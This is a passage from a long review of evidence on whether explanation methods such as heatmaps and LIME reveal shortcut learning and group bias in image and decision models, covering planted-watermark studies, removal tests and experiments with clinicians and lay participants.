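They found much the same with a cue that affects the whole picture. In another collection, they darkened half the animal photographs and brightened half the vehicle photographs. The resulting models scored 0.97 on images with the same pattern and 0.64 when brightness was no longer a cue. Four of the five methods gave more importance to lightness in brighter images, whether or not the model had learned to use it. The fifth, an older method called deconvolution, responded to both darkening and brightening only in models that had learned the shortcut.

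The 2% to 3% figure makes the heatmaps look somewhat worse than they are, because it includes test images without watermarks, on which the 80/20 and 50/50 models can differ little. A rough calculation from the averages and standard errors for watermarked cats alone suggests that, with LRP-ε, a watermarked cat explained for the 80/20 models would score higher than another watermarked cat explained for the 50/50 models about 73% of the time, where 50% would be chance. The heatmaps therefore contain some information about the shortcut, but a viewer would need a second model to extract it, as with the clean copy of the hand model.

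### Features that help a model without predicting anything

A heatmap can also highlight an irrelevant-looking feature because the model really does use it, and uses it well. Suppose a program estimates bone density from two numbers taken from an X-ray. One is the brightness of the bone, which depends on both its density and the machine's exposure setting. The other is the brightness of an empty corner, which depends only on the exposure:

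bone brightness = density + exposure

corner brightness = exposure

The best model subtracts the second number (exposure, shown in the corner) from the first (density plus exposure). For a patient with a density of 5 and an exposure of 2, it computes 7 − 2 = 5. For another with the same density and an exposure of 4, it computes 9 − 4 = 5. The corner is unrelated to density and can't predict it alone, but the model needs it to remove exposure from the first number, so a faithful heatmap will highlight it.

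Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor*, because it removes noise from another feature. To a radiographer, a bright empty corner looks like a shortcut. If she reports it and the developer makes the model ignore the corner, the model gets worse. Clark and colleagues extend the point to sex and race, which a model may use only to remove their influence from other inputs. That could be desirable.

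A watermark could act as a suppressor when it overlaps the animal, since the model may have to subtract it to detect what is underneath. But this doesn't explain the main result, because it would have made the 50/50 models highlight the watermark more than models trained without watermarks, and they highlighted it less.

### Objections to the watermark study

As of December 2026, no defender of these heatmap methods seems to have published a direct reply. At least three objections deserve consideration.

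Many heatmap methods give each pixel a positive score if it supports the answer and a negative score if it counts against it. Clark and colleagues dropped the sign of each pixel's score before averaging, which could have hidden a real difference between models. Suppose four watermark pixels score +3, +2, +3 and +2 in a model that treats the watermark as evidence for "dog", and +3, −2, −3 and +2 in a model that doesn't. Both sets average 2.5 without the signs, but the second averages 0 with them.

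Nobody seems to have repeated the cat and dog experiment while keeping the signs of the scores, but Hinns and Martens (2025) come close in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*. Their software divides each image into named parts, such as "eyes" and "mane", and averages the signed scores within each part before dropping the sign. They trained models to tell horses from zebras and put watermarks on varying shares of the zebra images. The heatmaps revealed this shortcut at a lower share than the accuracy figures did. Once 15% of the zebras had a watermark, it clearly ranked among the influential parts. At 25%, its average rank was about 2.3 out of 12, yet adding watermarks to the test images changed accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points.

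This suggests that signs matter, but the watermark appeared only on zebras, so the experiment can't show whether the method would have ignored a watermark equally common on both animals. The researchers had also told the software to look for a watermark.

Another objection concerns the starting point of the calculation. Clark and colleagues reversed the colour coding, so that 0 meant white instead of black. The pictures looked the same and the models performed equally well. But Integrated Gradients, LRP-ε and a related method called Gradient SHAP now mostly gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. This looks damning until one considers the formula for Integrated Gradients:

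importance = (pixel value − reference value) × average sensitivity

The usual reference value is 0, so a black pixel gets zero importance under ordinary coding, and a white pixel does under reversed coding, however much the model relies on it. Reversing the code therefore means explaining why the score differs from a white image's score instead of a black image's. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that attributions have meaning only relative to choices such as the reference value, which researchers should report. On this view, part of the reversal is to be expected. The choice of reference can't fully explain it, because deconvolution and the other LRP variant still highlighted the watermark in all three kinds of model under the reversed code. The explanation is also of little help to a doctor, who is unlikely to know what reference the software used.

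The last objection concerns the horse-tag case. Clark and colleagues suggest that LRP highlighted the tag because it was prominent, and that the tag's link to horses was a coincidence that made the method look good. But LRP highlighted the tag for only one of the two models in that study, and editing the photographs confirmed that this model relied on it. Prominence alone would not produce that difference, although the two models were of very different types and LRP had to work differently on each.

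These objections limit the scope of the result but don't refute it. With default settings on a standard image network, a viewer can infer little from a highlighted watermark about whether the model relies on it.

### How many alarms would be true

A test that often raises false alarms is especially weak when real faults are uncommon. In an invented example, a regulator examines 1,000 models, 100 of which rely on a shortcut. Reviewers see a suspicious heatmap for 80% of these and for 50% of the 900 clean models.

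- True alarms: 80% of 100 = 80
- False alarms: 50% of 900 = 450
- Share of alarms that are true: 80 ÷ 530 = about 15%

Before anyone checked, a given model had a 10% chance of having a shortcut. An alarm raises that chance to only 15%, so a developer who investigates every report will find nothing about 17 times out of 20. The absence of an alarm is a little more informative, because only 20 of the 470 models without one, or about 4%, have a shortcut. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help far more than catching the remaining shortcuts. If the rate fell from 50% to 10%, nearly half of the alarms would be correct.

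### When the cue is missing from the image

Heatmaps can also miss shortcuts that depend on something being absent, and better calculation may not fix this. A heatmap distributes importance among the pixels of the image it explains. If a model classifies an X-ray as healthy because it has no tag, there is no tag to highlight. The heatmap could highlight the empty corner instead, but the cat and dog experiment suggests that it doesn't. In the 80/20 version, 80% of the images without a watermark were cats, so a missing watermark was as good a clue as a present one. Yet all five methods gave roughly average importance, between 1.0 and 1.2, to the area where the watermark would have been.

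This matters most after deployment. The hypothetical arthritis model fails at the second hospital because the machines there don't print tags. The doctors there see the errors, but they can't find the cause by looking at their own X-rays.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, look for the cause in the training images instead. They added a red square to every training image of a sheep but to none of the cow images. The model then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one of these mistakes, a standard heatmap method called Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep, so it did not reveal the problem.

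Their own method calculates how the model's internal settings would have to change to reduce its error on the misclassified sheep, and does the same for each training image. It scores the similarity of the two changes from −1 to 1. If they point in the same direction, training on that image would help with the sheep. The method then measures how much each pixel of the training image affects the score and draws the result as a heatmap on the image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the heatmap highlighted the square.

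This improves on an ordinary ranking of training images, which shows a row of sheep and leaves the viewer to find what they share. It also worked for a test image without the cue, whereas Adebayo and colleagues had advised using a test image that contains the cue. To check that the highlighted pixels mattered, Bacha and George kept only the top 20% of pixels in training images from another collection and trained the model on them for one more step. On average, this reduced the error on the test image, while keeping a random 20% increased it.

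The method needs the model's internal settings, its training images and the correct answer for the test image. A developer may have all three, but a doctor has only the correct answer. She could still help by reporting the error, even if the explanation was useless. The evidence so far comes mainly from tests with one conspicuous red square, and a person still has to recognise the highlighted region as a fault. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) extends the tracing of patches in training images to models that handle both pictures and text.

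Outsiders can also search for whatever triggers a given answer. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) connects a language model to an image generator. The language model writes a description, the generator draws it, and the classifier under test scores the picture. The language model then revises the description to raise the score, and the cycle repeats. This produces a list of words that strongly trigger the answer, which for the arthritis model might include "hospital tag". The method needs only the classifier's output probabilities, and it found known spurious correlations in two public collections, one of birds and one of faces. It can find only cues that the language model can describe and the generator can draw.

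### Removing the cue and running the model again

The way to catch false alarms is to remove the suspected cue and run the model again. If the answer doesn't change, the model probably wasn't relying on the cue for that image, even if the heatmap highlighted it strongly.

Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, automate this. A user names a concept, such as "smiling". The software finds the 50 images that show it most clearly, locates the relevant region in each and covers it up. It then calculates

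reliance = model's score for the original image − score for the covered image

and averages the results. If a model is 90% sure that a smiling face is male and only 60% sure once the mouth is covered, the reliance for that image is 0.3. The method needs no access to the model's internal workings. Applied to software that writes captions, it revealed group bias. Several models tended to write captions about men when an image contained a tie or a toaster, and about women when it contained a cake or a hair dryer.

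Tokas and colleagues also measured how well other methods predict the effect of covering a concept. A widely used concept-based method did poorly, with rank correlations of 0.19 to 0.32 on faces and 0.03 to 0.12 on everyday scenes, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their own method did best, but the comparison favours it because the benchmark was also a removal test.

The most encouraging results with planted shortcuts also come from changing the input. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that read an image together with a text, such as a chest X-ray and its report. The software searches for a small edit to the image, the text or both that changes the model's answer. It then restores the original image alone, the original text alone, and both together, and records how far the score recovers each time. A person reviews cases where the balance between image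 and text is unusual, along with the edit.

In one example, a model diagnosed a collapsed lung although the report said there was none. The image accounted for 87% of the effect, and the edit pointed to a tube. Removing the tube changed the diagnosis. The researchers also planted a hospital marker in 6% of a set of chest X-ray studies. Their method separated the cases that relied on the marker from the rest with an AUROC of 1.000, and its edits largely coincided with the marker's position. The marker's rarity suits the method, which looks for unusual cases and might miss reliance on a marker that appeared in half the X-rays.

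Removal tests can also mislead. X-rays don't normally contain black rectangles, so the model may react to the rectangle instead of the missing tag. Tokas and colleagues therefore choose among seven ways of covering a region, and the COVID-19 researchers compared their edits with random patches of the same size.

Removing a suppressor also changes the model's output, so a change after removal doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut. In the bone density example, blacking out the corner changes the estimate from 5 to 7. A better test makes a change that could really happen. A higher exposure brightens the whole X-ray, including both the bone and the corner, and the estimate stays at 5. A tag can be present or absent in real images, so pasting it in or painting it out is a realistic test.

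Even an imperfect removal test makes reports much more useful. Suppose the regulator runs one on the 530 models with alarms, and it confirms 95% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones. That leaves 76 true alarms and about 23 false ones, so 77% of the confirmed alarms are true, compared with 15% of alarms before the test.

Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score tests for a shortcut by adding the cue to images, running the model again and counting the changed answers. It detected the blurred background, which every heatmap method missed. A developer could run the same test on a few hundred images, but someone would first have to think of checking for blur.

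## Experiments on whether people notice a shortcut

A heatmap that highlights a hospital tag helps only if the viewer recognizes that relying on the tag is a fault. To find out how often people do, researchers build models with known faults, show them to participants with and without explanations, and compare the responses. In one well-known experiment, nearly all participants noticed the fault. In a much larger experiment, explanations had no clear effect on clinicians misled by a biased model. Much of the difference between these results seems to depend on what participants knew or could guess before they saw an explanation.

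### Huskies, wolves and snow

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used explanation method. LIME divides a photograph into patches, hides random selections of them and runs the model on each altered copy. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the model's score from which patches are visible. If the "wolf" score averages 0.9 with the snow visible and 0.3 with it hidden, and hardly changes when the animal's face is hidden, the snow gets a weight of about 0.6 and the face almost none. The viewer sees only the patches with the largest weights.

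To test whether this helps people, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of huskies and wolves, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers but no explanations. The classifier was right on eight and wrong on two, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators independently judged whether each student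 had mentioned the snow or the background.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Twelve students named snow before seeing the explanations, and at least 13 of the other 15 named it afterward. The experiment also directly measures whether people notice the shortcut, because the students had to say in their own words what the classifier was using.

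The experiment had no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, though, so some of the 13 students might have worked out the answer anyway, especially once the repeated question suggested that there was something to find. It didn't include a sound classifier either, so we can't tell how many students would have said that a good model relied on a shortcut. The two mistakes were also very informative because each broke the usual pairing of snow and animal, and twelve students worked out the answer from them without explanations. A radiographer using a finished product may not learn that an answer was wrong until much later, and nobody asks her how she thinks the model works.

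*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) deals with the first of these problems. It also used a biased set of huskies and wolves, but it compared people who saw explanations with people who didn't. Participants studied examples of the model's answers and then predicted its answers to new images. Someone who has worked out that the model relies on the background should predict better than someone who thinks it recognises wolves. The researchers divided the accuracy of those who had seen explanations by the accuracy of those who hadn't, so a score above 1 means that the explanations helped.

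Three heatmap methods (Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad, and one that covers parts of the image in turn) scored significantly better than no explanation, so the benefit in this kind of task is probably real. But none of the methods helped with the harder task of understanding a model's failures on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. The simple gradient method was one of the worst for the huskies and wolves but the best in another task, so a method's success in one task doesn't reliably predict its success in others.

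Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis on explaining image models, also distinguishes between simple settings, where heatmaps are sufficient for finding biases, and complex ones, where they are ineffective. One of the two reasons he considers is that heatmaps show which part of an image influenced the model but not what in that part mattered, a limitation also seen with the COVID-19 detectors. This hardly matters in the husky example, because the highlighted area contains only snow.

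### Two hundred people, some of them warned

The students in the husky experiment had to guess that something was wrong. In an experiment that accompanied their computed comparisons of explanations, Adebayo and colleagues told some participants what to look for. They asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers, some of which were sound and some of which had a planted shortcut. They told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. The participants included 51 machine-learning researchers or practitioners and 52 people with no familiarity with the field.

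Participants saw the model's outputs alone or with one of three kinds of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Unwarned, sound model | Unwarned, shortcut model | Warned, sound model | Warned, shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
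| Concept-based | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among unwarned participants, those who saw no explanations gave both the shortcut model and the sound model a 4. Every kind of explanation lowered the shortcut model's rating to 3, but the ranking of training images also lowered the sound model's rating to 3. People who saw that ranking had become more sceptical of both models, which is of little use on its own because it doesn't help them tell a model with a shortcut from a sound one.

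A better measure is the gap between the two models in the same row. Among unwarned people, that gap was one point with heatmaps or concept-based explanations and zero without explanations, so these explanations helped a little. Still, 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital whose reviewers all answer 3 doesn't know whether to use the model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led unwarned participants to reject the shortcut models conclusively.

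Only warned people with concept-based explanations gave a median rating below the middle of the scale. Their median was 2 for the shortcut model and 3 for the sound model. Unwarned people with the same explanations also rated the models one point apart, so the warning seems to have made people more cautious without making them better at telling the models apart. For heatmap users, the warning changed neither median.

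We can't conclude much more from these numbers. Medians in whole points are a coarse measure, and in one row the result is the opposite of what we would expect, because warned people without explanations preferred the shortcut model. A rating also doesn't show why someone chose it. Someone may choose 3 because the heatmap looks fuzzy, without having noticed the tag. The participants did give reasons, but the medians don't show how many named the planted cue, so they are weaker evidence about noticing than the count of students who named snow.

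People can also overlook faults in models that are far easier to understand than a neural network. Adebayo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with models that predict house prices from a weighted sum. Participants could see the weights but still found it hard to spot the model's mistakes.

### Clinicians and a model that relied on age

Doctors use a diagnostic tool to treat patients, and judging the model is at most a side task. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical software, has nevertheless called on developers to let clinicians review a model's logic.

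In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested how well this works in an online experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants across 13 US states. Each participant was asked to read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged the likelihood of three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

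Clinicians assessed the first two patients without AI, and their accuracy of 73.0% served as the baseline. For the next six patients, they saw a model's estimates, three from a standard model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. For the ninth, they saw advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the model's estimates and 231 to see the estimates without heatmaps.

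One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted features unrelated to pneumonia, such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that her team considered these explanations obvious. They had expected clinicians to notice that the model was not working properly and to stop relying on it.

The table gives the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

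| Model | Estimates alone | Estimates with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Out of 100 judgements, clinicians got about 73 right on their own, 62 with a biased model, and 64 with a biased model and heatmaps. Jabbour and colleagues estimated the improvement from heatmaps at 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so it could easily be chance. An improvement at the upper end of that interval would recover well over half of the accuracy lost with the biased model. Heatmaps may therefore have a modest benefit, but they are very unlikely to recover all of the lost accuracy.

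Most of the loss without explanations was in specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient didn't have. Heatmaps did little to prevent this.

The experiment measured diagnoses, and a clinician could have made a wrong one for several reasons. She may have ignored the heatmap, looked at it and seen nothing wrong, or found it odd and followed the estimate anyway. If most clinicians had recognised the fault and discarded the estimates, accuracy should have returned close to 73%, so widespread recognition is unlikely. A few could have recognised it without noticeably changing the average, and a report from one of them may be enough to alert the developers.

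This shortcut was also harder to recognise than snow. A viewer had to connect a bright patch on the X-ray to bone density, then bone density to age, and then infer a rule linking age to pneumonia. Even a clinician who worked this out might not object, since pneumonia is more common in old people. Each clinician also saw only three patients with biased estimates, alongside three with sensible ones.

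The setting and sample also limit the result. Participants took a web survey and were younger than average for their professions. Clinicians with more training in reading such explanations might have done better. According to Malcom and Smith, Jabbour's view is that a clinician first has to understand what the explanation is communicating.

### Right answers with wrong reasons

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested written explanations instead of heatmaps. They had 101 US radiologists each diagnose the same 20 published cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The others had help from GPT-4, which newer language models have since surpassed. They saw either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with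 step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues think accuracy improved because the reasoning helped radiologists judge when to override the model. Their figures on how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's only partly support this explanation.

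| GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation | Bare diagnosis | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right, explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who read its step-by-step reasoning adopted its diagnosis 30.4% of the time, about as often as those who got only a diagnosis and much less often than those who got a list of five diagnoses. These figures rest on few cases, since the step-by-step version was wrong on only four of the 20.

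Part of the gain in accuracy may have come from better advice. GPT-4 diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis. The step-by-step group still did better after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases where all three forms of advice were equally right or equally wrong. They point out that this restriction also removes the cases where the form of the advice could matter most.

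The second row of the table is closest to the shortcut problem because GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis with a faulty explanation. Radiologists who read faulty step-by-step reasoning agreed with the diagnosis 94.0% of the time, slightly more often than those who read sound reasoning. This doesn't show whether they noticed the fault, because a radiologist who spotted it and still considered the diagnosis correct would count as agreeing. The trial measured accuracy and reliance, and it had no planted shortcut. GPT-4 on its own was also more accurate than any of the groups, so a radiologist could have raised her score by agreeing with it more often.

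He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, supplied bad explanations on purpose. Their software recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and lists the ten factors that contributed most, such as a recent blood glucose reading. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the list so that factors appeared with one another's effects, without telling the eight clinicians taking part. Experts checked that the shuffled lists didn't happen to match some rare but plausible situation.

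With proper explanations, the clinicians benefited from the software, according to a score that combines dose accuracy with the clinician's confidence. With shuffled explanations, the benefit shrank and sometimes turned into harm, and junior doctors were affected most. Clinicians who recognised that the explanations were nonsense could have ignored them and used the recommended dose alone, so the explanations probably influenced some of them. But because the score includes confidence, a doctor who noticed something odd and became less sure could also have scored lower. He and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone noticed, and eight people are too few for firm conclusions.

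A more serious problem for user reporting is that this software's normal explanations could hide errors in its dosing model. To make the explanations acceptable to doctors, the researchers added penalties for conflicts with medical knowledge, such as listing a rise in blood glucose as a reason for less insulin. The penalties change how the explanation is calculated but leave the dosing model as it was. As intended, the software's top ten factors then included more of those that experts considered most important, 80.6% instead of 58.6%. But if the dosing model did respond to glucose in the wrong direction, the explanation would now be less likely to show it, and doctors who saw a plausible list would have nothing to report.

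*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured it. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for instance by checking whether clinicians went along with wrong answers. Two of the six had positive results, two had negative results, one had mixed results, and one found no effect.

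In one of the negative studies, clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time even on cases chosen because it had misclassified them. In the other negative study, more detailed explanations made diagnoses less accurate. Both positive studies used explanations designed to provoke thought. One deliberately added friction to the decision, and the other presented contrasting explanations. Most of the 51 studies were small, with a median of ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of them at high risk of bias.

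These six studies address the question more directly than the many surveys of trust. But a doctor can reject a wrong diagnosis because it contradicts the patient's symptoms, without looking at the explanation. A model with a shortcut is also usually right, so doctors rarely have a wrong diagnosis to reject.

### What helped people notice

People seem to notice a shortcut much more easily when it is a visible cue that anyone can name. Snow is the clearest example. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, only one explanation led warned participants to reject a model, and it did so for visible cues. Bone density is hard to see, and the viewer also has to know what it stands for.

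Knowledge of the subject also helps people notice a shortcut if the explanation is specific enough to contradict, as the asthma rule was. The clinicians in Jabbour's study had plenty of medical knowledge, but a bright patch on an X-ray is less specific than that rule.

There is limited evidence that users with the right knowledge sometimes object to implausible explanations. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, an experiment on prescribing, the AI listed the factors behind its suggestions. The list did not significantly increase how closely participants followed the AI, but in comments after the experiment, several remarked that some factors did not seem physiologically plausible.

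A developer relying on users' reports would want this kind of comment, but it is unclear what investigating it would have revealed. The model may have had a fault, the list may have been unfaithful to the model, or the model may have found a real pattern that the participants didn't know. The paper raises the possibility that more complex explanations would satisfy such users and lead more of them to follow the advice. A developer who made the explanations more complex without first checking the model could remove a useful warning sign.

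People are less willing to follow a biased model if they are already suspicious of it, even without explanations. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, invented a disease that people could diagnose from the proportion of dark and light cells in a tissue sample. Participants classified 60 samples with suggestions from a simulated AI that kept making the same kind of mistake, then 25 samples on their own. In the first experiment, with 175 students, some were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some that it was right 80% of the time, and some nothing about its accuracy. The first two messages were equivalent, but stressing the errors did more to stop people from following bad suggestions and from repeating the AI's bias when they worked alone.

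A general warning about errors and bias also reduced the bias that people picked up. But in the third experiment, warned participants with the AI still made more errors than participants without it, on a task that was easy to do unaided.

A developer can put a general warning on every product, but can write a specific one, such as "look out for hospital tags", only after finding the shortcut. The experiments with warned participants are therefore better evidence of whether people can confirm a suspected shortcut than of whether they can discover an unknown one.

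The remaining condition is seeing several cases, or several models, side by side. The best evidence for it comes from another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues. They trained two classifiers to tell whether an online message was about Christianity or atheism. The first relied partly on accidental clues, such as authors' names and details in the message headers. They removed many of these clues from the training data for the second. In the ordinary test, the first classifier was 94.0% accurate and the second 88.6%. On web pages about the same two subjects, the first fell to 57.3% and the second to 69.0%.

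Online workers with a basic knowledge of religion and no expertise in machine learning saw explanations of both classifiers side by side, with up to six words highlighted in each of up to six messages. They chose the classifier they expected to perform better in the real world. Each version of the display was tested with 100 workers. In every version they were good at picking the second classifier, although the ordinary test would have favoured the first. In an earlier study that Ribeiro and colleagues cite, people looked at many mistakes by a classifier trained on the same kind of data, without these explanations, and did not notice its serious problems.

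Workers also did much better when software picked messages whose explanations together covered as many important words as possible. If the explanations of two messages both highlight "host" and "posting", from the headers, and a third highlights "church" and "Bible", someone with time for only two messages learns more from the third and one of the others than from the first two. The software gives each word an importance that grows with its weight across all the messages, adds up the importance of every word that appears at least once in the selected explanations, and looks for the selection with the highest total.

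The workers had an easier task than a user of a deployed system would. They knew that one of the two classifiers was better, so guessing would have been right half the time, and they could see from the cleaned-up version what sensible reasons looked like. A radiographer has only one model, but the developer could give her past cases chosen in this way, which would at least let her see that the explanations repeatedly highlight the same corner of the image.

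## Experiments on whether people notice unfair treatment of a group

Unlike a hospital tag, which is visible in a single X-ray, group bias is a difference in rates across many people. To help viewers notice it, a developer can explain a single decision or display results by group. An explanation might show that a loan applicant's job counted for her and her college counted against her, while a group-level display might show that the model approves 60% of men and 40% of women. In experiments with explanations of single decisions, people noticed sex bias when the explanation named sex but missed it when the explanation named a proxy for sex. With a group-level display, most people identified the group that fared worst, although many of them understood the figures poorly.

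### Gendered words in an explanation

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) compared two models that made the same mistakes, but only one gave explanations that mentioned gender. With the help of an AI recommendation, 600 people read 14 short online biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. The AI was right about eight of the 14. Its six mistakes all followed gender stereotypes, with three women professors labeled as teachers and three men teachers labeled as professors.

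One group of participants saw only the recommendations. The others also saw coloured highlights on the words that most influenced the recommendations. The researchers produced these highlights with LIME, the method from the husky experiment. For some participants, the highlights came from a model that could use only job-related words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". For the rest, they came from a model that could use only words that predict gender, including "husband" and "wife" but also "dance" and "engineering", which readers may not recognise as gendered. The researchers picked biographies on which the two models agreed, so everyone got the same recommendations.

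Participants who saw gendered words highlighted rated the AI as less fair, and people who rated it as less fair overrode it more often. Gallaga reports in the University of Texas news article *When Should Humans Override AI?* that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the highlighted words related to gender than when they related to the job. These overrides were no more accurate, and neither kind of highlight made participants better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

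The gendered highlights did narrow the gap in error rates between women and men, while the job-related highlights widened it. A gap can narrow without anyone spotting a mistake. In an invented example with the same mix of biographies, participants become suspicious and reject four of the AI's 12 stereotyped recommendations, two of them wrong and two of them right:

| | AI's recommendations | After the overrides |
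|---|---|---|
| Women professors called teachers | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Men professors called teachers | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Men teachers called professors | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Women teachers called professors | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Total mistakes | 6 | 6 |

Among professors, the gap between women and men falls from 75 percentage points to 17, yet there are as many mistakes as before.

Job-related highlights are more worrying than gendered ones for a safeguard that depends on users' reports, because users who saw them would have had little reason to complain, even though the AI was making the same mistakes about women. Complaints about the gendered words would still be worth reading, since a model that identifies professors by the word "husband" may well do badly on other biographies. But Schoeffer and colleagues point out that keeping gender out of a model is neither necessary nor sufficient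 for fair outcomes, so the presence of gendered words is a poor guide to whether the outcomes are fair to women.

### Sex and a college that stands in for it

Viewers at least have a chance to notice unfair treatment when highlights name gender. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the explanation names a proxy for gender instead. They took real records of small loans and assigned each borrower an invented sex so that women repaid late more often. They also assigned each borrower an invented college, in some cases a women's college. Simple models trained on these records learned to favour men.

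The 350 participants, all in the United States, predicted whether applicants would repay on time, with help from the AI's prediction. Some saw each applicant's sex, and others saw the college but not the sex. Some also saw a bar chart explaining how much each feature pushed the prediction towards "complete" or "late". Among the first ten applicants, the AI approved three of five men and two of five women. Nobody mentioned fairness until participants had finished these ten. They then rated whether the AI was fair across genders and gave their reasons for disagreeing with it.

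The table gives the difference that explanations made at this stage. "Approved" means that the participant expected the applicant to repay on time.

| | Sex shown | College shown |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the AI as fair | −0.89 points | +0.11 points (not significant) |
| Gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing | +33 percentage points | −3 percentage points (not significant) |
| Women approved | −13 percentage points | −7 percentage points |

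People noticed the bias when the chart had a bar for sex, and many wrote that they had tried to ignore gender. A chart with a bar for college made no significant difference to how fair they thought the AI was.

Some arithmetic helps to explain why the college hid the bias. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for loans. Thirty of the women went to a women's college and none of the men did. The model refuses 80% of applicants from women's colleges and 40% of everyone else. It then refuses 24 of the 30 women from women's colleges and 28 of the other 70, which makes 52 women, compared with 40 men. In general, for a proxy like this,

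gap between groups = effect of the proxy × difference in how common it is

Here that is (80% − 40%) × (30% − 0%) = 12 percentage points. An explanation gives the viewer some idea of the proxy's effect, because it shows the college counting against the applicant. It doesn't show how common such colleges are among women and men, so the viewer has to know that already. Someone who doesn't know that Bryn Mawr is a women's college sees only an unfavourable judgement of a college. Several participants accepted that judgement, and one wrote of an applicant from a women's college that she "didn't go to a good college".

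Bryn Mawr is also an unusually easy proxy to recognize, since a viewer who knows it is a women's college can infer that penalizing it penalizes women. The same 12-point gap could come from ten features that each raise the refusal rate by 10 points and are each 12 points more common among women. Each feature would add only 1.2 points to the gap. A viewer would have to suspect all ten, and none would stand out in the chart.

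The most discouraging result, in the bottom row of the table, is that explanations lowered the share of women whom participants approved, even when participants had noticed the bias. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people rationalise the AI's predictions. Explanations also made participants more accurate by the researchers' measure, but only because the repayment records had the same bias as the model. Participants who noticed the bar for sex in the chart could have taken it for useful information. One wrote later that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

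Before the next ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the AI had approved women at about two-thirds the rate for men, below the 80% that US discrimination law uses as a warning sign. Some of those who saw colleges also got a chart of which colleges women and men tended to attend. Among people with explanations who received both the approval comparison and the chart, the fairness rating fell by 0.66 points and the share of women they approved rose by 10 percentage points. Without the chart, the changes were 0.43 points and 7 percentage points.

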